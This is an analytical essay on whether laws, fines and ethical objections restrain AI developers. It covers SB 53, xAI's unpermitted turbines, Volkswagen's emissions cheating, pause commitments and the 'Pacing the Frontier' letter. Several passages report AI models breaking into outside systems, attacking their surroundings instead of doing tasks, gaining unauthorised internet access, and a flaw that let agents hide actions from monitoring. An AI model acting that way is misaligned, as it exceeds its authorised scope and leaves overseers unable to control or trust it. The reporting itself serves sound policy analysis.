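In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight promises about safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders probe its models for dangerous behaviour. They gave a company a point for each indicator where material it had published by the end of 2024 provided enough evidence that it had kept its promise. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst at protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

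A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores could also be too high, because the evidence came entirely from the companies' own accounts.

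The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. This is evidence against the idea that wealth makes companies careless about promises, but large companies also publish more, which raises their scores under this method.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a pledge that bears more directly on prevention. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that a company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies also promised to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. After that summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the pledge.

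That test is strict, since a company fails if its plan lacks even one element. A March 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta and xAI among the eleven companies with published policies, although xAI's was only a draft. Other signatories, such as the Chinese company 01.AI, had published nothing. Publishing a policy is much easier than cancelling a model, so even a perfect record of publication would be little evidence of whether a company would cancel one.

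The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is 4, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades reflect how safe the experts think each company's practices are, not whether it obeys the law. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

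The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped voluntary promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. But it also found that the same four companies, along with xAI, had published or expanded their safety frameworks as deadlines approached for complying with American and European laws that carried fines. This suggests that how developers treat voluntary commitments is a poor guide to how they will treat binding rules. Some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits, however, so the companies may have done little more than the law required.

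Mistral is at the bottom of the index even though it is based in the European Union, which counts against the idea that strict laws produce careful companies. But the index stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

### OpenAI and California

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises binding by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The first public accusation under the law came about five weeks after it took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for extra safeguards on such models in case they deceived people or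 sabotaged safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The attorney general's office refused to confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the accusation remains unproven.

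Under SB 53, developers write their own rules, so they can escape a duty by arguing about what those rules mean, without openly defying the law. A ban based on training compute would leave less room for such disputes.

The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI revealed it although that law did not require it to. On 16 November 2026, California instead sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then answered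 subpoenas with little more than public information.

OpenAI says it has cooperated with the attorney general and that California has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the case yet.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. A million such people would bring the total to $5 billion.

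The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its alleged misconduct and to change its practices. The second demand could matter more, because a judge who found OpenAI's testing to be a public nuisance might restrict the testing itself, which SB 53 gives the state no power to do.

California also sued OpenAI, despite having a lot to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for half of it, and the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Wealth and economic importance therefore don't protect a developer from being sued, though the state has not yet won.

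### xAI's gas turbines

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from air-pollution law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran as many as 35 gas turbines without permits at its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. E&E News' *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* reports that the company did not apply for permits until six months after it started running them. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials maintained xAI didn't need permits, despite longstanding federal policy that it did. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and the company removed the other 20. Opponents had wanted the county to shut the site down and fine xAI.

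That month an xAI manager said the company planned to copy and paste what it had done in Memphis, according to a letter from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. The civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) alleges in a lawsuit that xAI installed 27 turbines without an air permit in Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025. The number has since risen to 69. The turbines power a second Memphis data centre, about a mile away across the state line.

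xAI did have some official support. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company that it needed no permits because the turbines sat on trailers and were therefore "mobile" and "temporary". The US Justice Department then tried to have the lawsuit dismissed and called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security", as quoted in Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Judge Debra Brown refused. On 30 October 2026 she also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources, The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports.

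The court hasn't decided whether xAI is liable or whether it must switch the turbines off while the case continues. On 30 November the federal government was seeking permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). xAI plans to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027 (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*), when a permanent plant should replace them. If the case lasts that long, the first turbines will have powered the data centre for almost two years before any final judgment.

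A delay like this would defeat a ban on human-level AI, because a court can't prevent a system that already exists. In a pollution case, a court can still make the polluter clean up or pay compensation years later.

The possible penalty is harder to dismiss, with a maximum of about €107,000 a day for each violation, according to TecnoAndroid. At that rate, one violation lasting a year would cost about €39 million. If the court treated each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for the year would exceed €1 billion.

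In another case, Mississippi's regulator concluded that the company had started building on its Southaven sites without the required water pollution permits. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the maximum penalty is $25,000 a day and that the company told investors it might pay up to $6.1 million. The company plans to build a $20 billion data centre there, so a penalty of that size would add about 0.03% to the cost. The company says it is cooperating and wants to settle.

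### Avoiding a rule without breaking it

A developer with good lawyers may be able to get a rule struck down instead of breaking it. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers of generative AI disclose their training data. It argued that the law unconstitutionally destroyed trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that xAI also sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act. A ban on human-level AI would face similar challenges, and a court might suspend the ban while it heard them.

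Developers sometimes lobby for stricter rules. OpenAI opposed California's earlier attempt at an AI safety law, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other people's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. It would also put little burden on OpenAI, since the company was already strengthening its own controls and the law would make rivals do the same. OpenAI's support for such a rule is therefore almost no evidence about whether it would accept one that stopped it from building its next model.

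Developers can also lawfully avoid a country's rules by keeping a product out of that country. In 2024 Meta withheld the Llama models that could process images from the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. This deprived European customers of the models but didn't stop Meta from developing them.

The threat of losing a market can also make a company comply quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, though it only had to change some privacy notices and controls to get its Italian customers back. Cases like this get less attention than alleged breaches, and routine compliance gets almost none, so news reports probably make developers look less obedient than they are.

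Moving an existing data centre is impractical, but a developer can choose where to build the next one. Whatever xAI's reasons for generating power in Mississippi, doing so put its turbines under a regulator that required no permit. A federal ban would remove the advantage of building in another state, but developers could still avoid it by building in another country.

### How Volkswagen cheated and what it paid

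Most disputes over AI developers are unresolved, so an older case from another industry gives a better idea of how far a rich company will go. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

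Official laboratory tests didn't detect the cheating because the software was designed to pass them. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. After the results came out in May 2014, the company blamed technical problems for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its diesel models for 2016.

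The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, equal to about 15% of its turnover in 2015. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, where a judge sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison. In 2025 a German court sent two more former managers to prison. Volkswagen still sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016.

The Volkswagen case shows that a large and respected company may knowingly break an important law for years, even when the eventual penalties are enormous. It also shows that a small group of outsiders can catch such a company if they have access to the product. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. Outsiders can't test an AI model that a developer keeps in-house, although the data centre would be much easier to notice than a few lines of software in a car.

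### When breaking a rule pays

A fine may not deter a rich developer if breaking the rule is worth more than the fine. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $20 billion, so the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected cost of breaking the rule is $300 million. Suppose also that breaking the rule puts the company three months ahead of its rivals, and that this lead is worth $1 billion in extra profit. The company then gains $700 million on average by breaking the rule, and would still gain $400 million if the fine were certain.

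Other penalties can reverse the result. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of the company's turnover, or $4 billion a year, and a quarter of that is profit. Losing the European market for two years would then cost the company $2 billion in profit. Suppose also that the company is worth $200 billion. Its owners would lose that amount if a government closed it.

| Penalty | Chance of suffering it | Expected cost | Average result of breaking the rule |
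|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | 50% | $0.3 billion | Gain of $0.7 billion |
| The fine and two years without the European market | 50% | $1.3 billion | Loss of $0.3 billion |
| Closure | 1% | $2 billion | Loss of $1 billion |

Closure is such a severe penalty that a 0.5% chance of it would cancel the whole gain. But the threat only deters a company that believes a government would carry it out. If the Justice Department defends a developer's data centre as vital to national security, the developer may reasonably put the chance of closure at close to zero.

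A halt to training could deter a company of any size, because it takes away the time the company hoped to gain by breaking the rules. If breaking a rule puts a developer three months ahead, and there is a 50% chance that a court will stop its training for six months, the expected gain is 3 − (0.5 × 6) = 0 months. The halt would need to cover the developer's work in every country, or the developer could continue training elsewhere.

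The risk of prison changes the calculation for executives. An executive who owns 1% of the company would gain about $7 million, on average, from a breach that risks only the fine. If the breach also carries a 5% chance of ten years in prison, the executive faces an average of six months there. Few people who are already rich would accept that trade. But if the executive thinks the chance of prison is only 0.1%, the average falls to less than four days. Severe penalties are a weak deterrent for people who don't expect to be caught, as may have been the case with Volkswagen's managers.

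Many companies obey laws that they could profitably break, because their directors and staff don't want to be criminals and a scandal can drive away customers and investors. Obedience is therefore more likely than the calculation suggests.

The lead could be worth far more than $1 billion, however, if it determined who built human-level AI first. In the example based on Amodei's figures, a company that supplied a large share of the world's labour would earn $3 trillion a year. Raising the chance of earning that for a single year by one percentage point is worth $30 billion in expected revenue, or 50 times the maximum fine. A developer that believes this much revenue is at stake will treat today's fines as a minor expense. To deter it, a government would have to threaten the revenue itself, by stopping the training or making it impossible to sell the result.

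## Whether ethical objections hold developers back

A rich developer may shrug off fines, but it still depends on staff, investors and customers. If enough of these people objected to human-level AI, they could stop it without any law. Each way of doing so would leave different evidence:

| What people might do | What would show that it works |
|---|---|
| Researchers refuse the work | A company cancels or postpones a model because it can't find staff |
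| Staff protest | Managers drop a plan they would otherwise have carried out, and no rival takes it up |
| A company promises to stop | It keeps the promise when doing so costs it money or its lead |
| Investors and customers withdraw | Careless developers struggle to raise money or sell their models |

### What a code of ethics changes

Professional societies publish codes of ethics partly to give engineers grounds for refusing harmful work. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals.

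The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM's code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, such as whether to copy an employer's data onto a personal drive to work at home. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

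The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One decision, which resembled the Volkswagen case, was whether to write software that evades a test. Judging from the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics would have written the software, as would 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that famous scandals may influence developers more than codes of ethics do, although students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways.

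The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% without it gave the same answer, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups of about 50. Both groups also read that their employer valued ethics, so the comparison measures only the code's added effect. The participants only said what they would do, with no job or salary at stake.

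*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites the experiment as showing that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero", but one test of hypothetical choices can't support that claim. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says several other studies suggest that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. But McNamara and colleagues mention several experiments in other fields where people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and some that found no effect.

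Commercial pressure may matter more than the wording of an ethics code. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 who put release deadlines first said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. These groups are small, but a race to build human-level AI would put developers under both pressures.

Even if everyone followed a code of ethics, human-level AI might still be built, because such codes mostly cover how to build software responsibly. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that whether a company should develop a particular tool at all is a question of business ethics, not one for individual developers or their teams to settle. That leaves the decision to managers and owners, who usually have the most to gain from going ahead.

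### Resignations and staff protests

A mass refusal could be a serious obstacle, since few people know how to train a frontier model. So far, individual resignations have affected politics more than staffing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* cites Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 as one reason worries about safety went mainstream. There is no public sign that Anthropic cancelled or postponed a model because he left.

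Employee protest changed Google's policy on military AI, but only for a time. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but the military continued the project with other contractors. In February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise, Google removed it from its AI principles. Its executives pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead.

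In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist similar pressure. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. For ethical objections to hold developers back, customers would have to reward restraint, but in this case a customer punished a company for it.

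All these protests were about how customers use AI. An engineer who won't work on weapons may still be willing to build human-level AI for offices and laboratories.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made an unusually explicit promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level needed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures.

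On 24 February 2026 a new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports on its models, and external review. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) notes that continuing is now at the company's discretion. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

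Anthropic said it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but that this hadn't happened. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

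This race argument may be right about the effect of one company pausing alone. But Anthropic's rivals were already racing when it promised to pause in 2023, and the promise mattered because it was supposed to hold despite that competition. A company that agrees to stop only when it is well ahead is agreeing to stop only when it has the least to lose.

A company can also easily rewrite its own rules. By May 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of its policy, the third revision in the roughly three months since it removed the pause commitment. Legislatures change laws too, but they have to vote in public, and the companies affected don't decide the result.

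### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work anyway. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards it for success.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Why | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra | Smaller training runs and tests |
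| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | Preparation of Astra for release |
| Anthropic, summer | External tests of hacking skills and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training | Its models' own break-ins during tests | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got limited internet access | Tests of its security by AI agents |
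| OpenAI, autumn | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No announced end | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Work on later models |

Beyond the two weeks lost to the summer pause, OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to publicly slow a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

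But OpenAI always intended to release Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56% of the time to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough and released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far.

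OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

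On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. This was a bigger sacrifice than a short pause, since OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. But the company still continued the series, and by December its newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra.

The two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every four months, losing 25 days of progress would shorten that length by about 13%. The real loss was probably smaller, because some research and training continued.

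It is also unclear how much of this restraint was ethically motivated. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of a staff letter in July. But both companies had just learned that their models had broken into other people's systems, which could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Even a company that cared only about profit would have wanted to fix that. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, hoped that next time the companies would act "proactively", before anyone lost control of a model.

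Each time a company paused training, it could resume once it was satisfied with its own safeguards. A developer could keep pausing and resuming this way until it reached human-level AI, as long as it could fix each problem it found. A danger that the developer couldn't fix would be a better test of whether ethics can prevent human-level AI, but so far no company has publicly abandoned its frontier work over such a danger.

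### The staff letter and the case for slowing down together

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amodei signed it. The letter had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) wrote about it in August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

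None of the signatories promised to stop work. They wanted the American government to back international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that these tools would make it possible to slow down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, which was easy because it didn't require either company to stop anything.

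Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In the earlier game with a 50% chance of disaster, a side should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. A developer with four rivals, any one of which could break the agreement, would need to be about 95% sure of each, since 0.95^4 is about 0.81. Few executives could be that confident about a competitor without some way to check.

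In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His call offers a way to check whether ethical objections hold developers back. His two main reasons, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face break-in suggested a more capable system could do far worse damage. He thought that within six to 12 months, AI agents acting against their developers' wishes might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

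He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

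Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, accepting evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. A company can take this step without falling behind, and the evaluators' reports could give rivals the confidence to slow down. The second step, coordinating a slowdown, is legally harder because competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei says some coordination will need government support. He still wants export controls on chips, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the democracies.

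Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and he says explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He believes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In a sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes principles for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build AI. For someone with this view, a strong ethical concern about AI is a reason to build it carefully.

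Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but doubts that the companies should regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown could help the leader keep its advantage, which gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious of the terms. But a self-interested proposal can still reduce the danger, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were behind, also backed this one, according to Alberto.

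In the two countries whose governments matter most, Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still called for both collective action by the labs and government intervention, and promised detailed proposals on pacing soon. Developers say they can't fully act on their ethical concerns without governments, so those concerns have led them back to regulation.

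### Investors and customers

Investors have shown little sign of withdrawing. The venture capital that AI companies attracted to California rose to hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026 despite the break-ins. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale and xAI had raised $20 billion in one funding round. xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment of safety practices, so companies can evidently raise money even with poor marks from outside experts.

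A public share sale could weaken restraint further. Anthropic was expected to tell investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion, and people who buy shares on that basis will want it to build systems that can do a large part of the world's work. They might support a short pause that avoids a lawsuit, but a permanent halt would destroy most of the value of their shares.

### Metzinger's moratorium on artificial suffering

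Most ethical objections to human-level AI concern harm to people, so a developer can answer them by promising to make it safe or to share the profits. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger raised the objection that the systems themselves might suffer, which would still apply if AI were safe and made everyone rich.

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He feared that conscious machines could cause an explosion of suffering, since people can copy software in enormous numbers. If a developer ran ten million copies of a system, and there was a 1% chance that they all suffered, the expected number of suffering beings would be 100,000.

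In 2021, Metzinger proposed a research programme that would gradually refine the rules as people learned more, and might end the moratorium early or extend it beyond 2050 (Metzinger).

How far the moratorium would restrict human-level AI depends on the words "knowingly risks". A machine might be able to do people's cognitive work without feeling anything, in which case the moratorium wouldn't apply to it. But no accepted test can show whether a machine is conscious. If the words are read strictly, any developer who admits that a very capable model might be conscious would have to stop, which would make this one of the broadest bans anyone has proposed. A looser reading would let developers avoid the ban by saying they don't believe their models feel anything.

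*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case is unsound because it rests on a category error, treating one kind of thing as another. If machines are not the kind of thing that can suffer, the objection fails, however capable they become. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about whether machines can suffer, which makes it easy for developers to carry on.

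No government has adopted the moratorium Metzinger proposed. More than five years of the proposed period have passed, and the main AI laws in Europe, the United States and China were written to protect people. His objection also lacks the political support that other objections have. Workers who fear for their jobs can strike or vote, but nobody can yet show that the beings he wants to protect would exist.

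## Technologies that law or ethics stopped, and those they did not

Unlike Metzinger's objection to artificial suffering, some objections have held back valuable technologies for decades. Two research projects collect such cases, partly to find out whether AI could be held back too.

### Two collections of cases

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, the group behind Heninger's and Grace's work, counts cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. A company that drops a product because it won't sell doesn't qualify, and neither does a government that gives up a weapon for its own safety. The cases are therefore better evidence about ethical objections to AI than about the fear of losing control of it, because losing control would endanger the developers too.

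Heninger has investigated three technologies, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people have forgone:

- geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century
- nuclear power, in the countries that restrict it: $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year
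- challenge trials, which test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers: $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic

No single company or country could have captured most of the value of the technologies that were stopped. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, faster vaccine trials might have saved thousands of people, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. According to the same essay, the profits from AI will probably be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering.

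Geoengineering is the clearest case of restraint through disapproval. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden that would not have released any particles, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people. But the taboo on studying geoengineering, which had lasted since 1974, collapsed quickly after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A few respected scientists can apparently end such a norm as well as uphold it, and AI research never had one.

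Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has a broader longlist of delayed, restrained and abandoned technologies, with about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. Maas's cases include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. They also include mechanised sawmills, which England went without for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

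One of his cases is AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Companies now spend far more on the same goal, so abandoning a technology for lack of results may only postpone it.

Maas warns that technologies nobody built are hard to study, because people remember the proposals that governments rejected less well than the weapons that armies used. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when a treaty, a moral objection or a quarrel between ministries stopped it. He therefore thinks historians probably underestimate how often restraint has succeeded.

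Failures can also go unnoticed, since a state that breaks a ban in secret appears to obey it. And a list of successes doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the attempts. For example, 160 successes would be a rate of 80% if people had tried to stop 200 technologies, but only 8% if they had tried to stop 2,000.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Klee bases his forecast on the American nuclear industry. He writes that the United States authorised no new reactors between 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and 2012, even though electricity sales almost doubled. His dates are correct. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, found no construction permits issued after 1979, and in February 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

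But regulators had few applicants to turn away. American utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

The utilities had commercial reasons to stop. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which badly hurt an industry that borrowed heavily to build. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent producers, so investors rather than customers began to bear the risk of cost overruns.

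Regulation mattered too, though much of its effect came before the accident. Heninger reports in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* cites a 1980 study's estimate that regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

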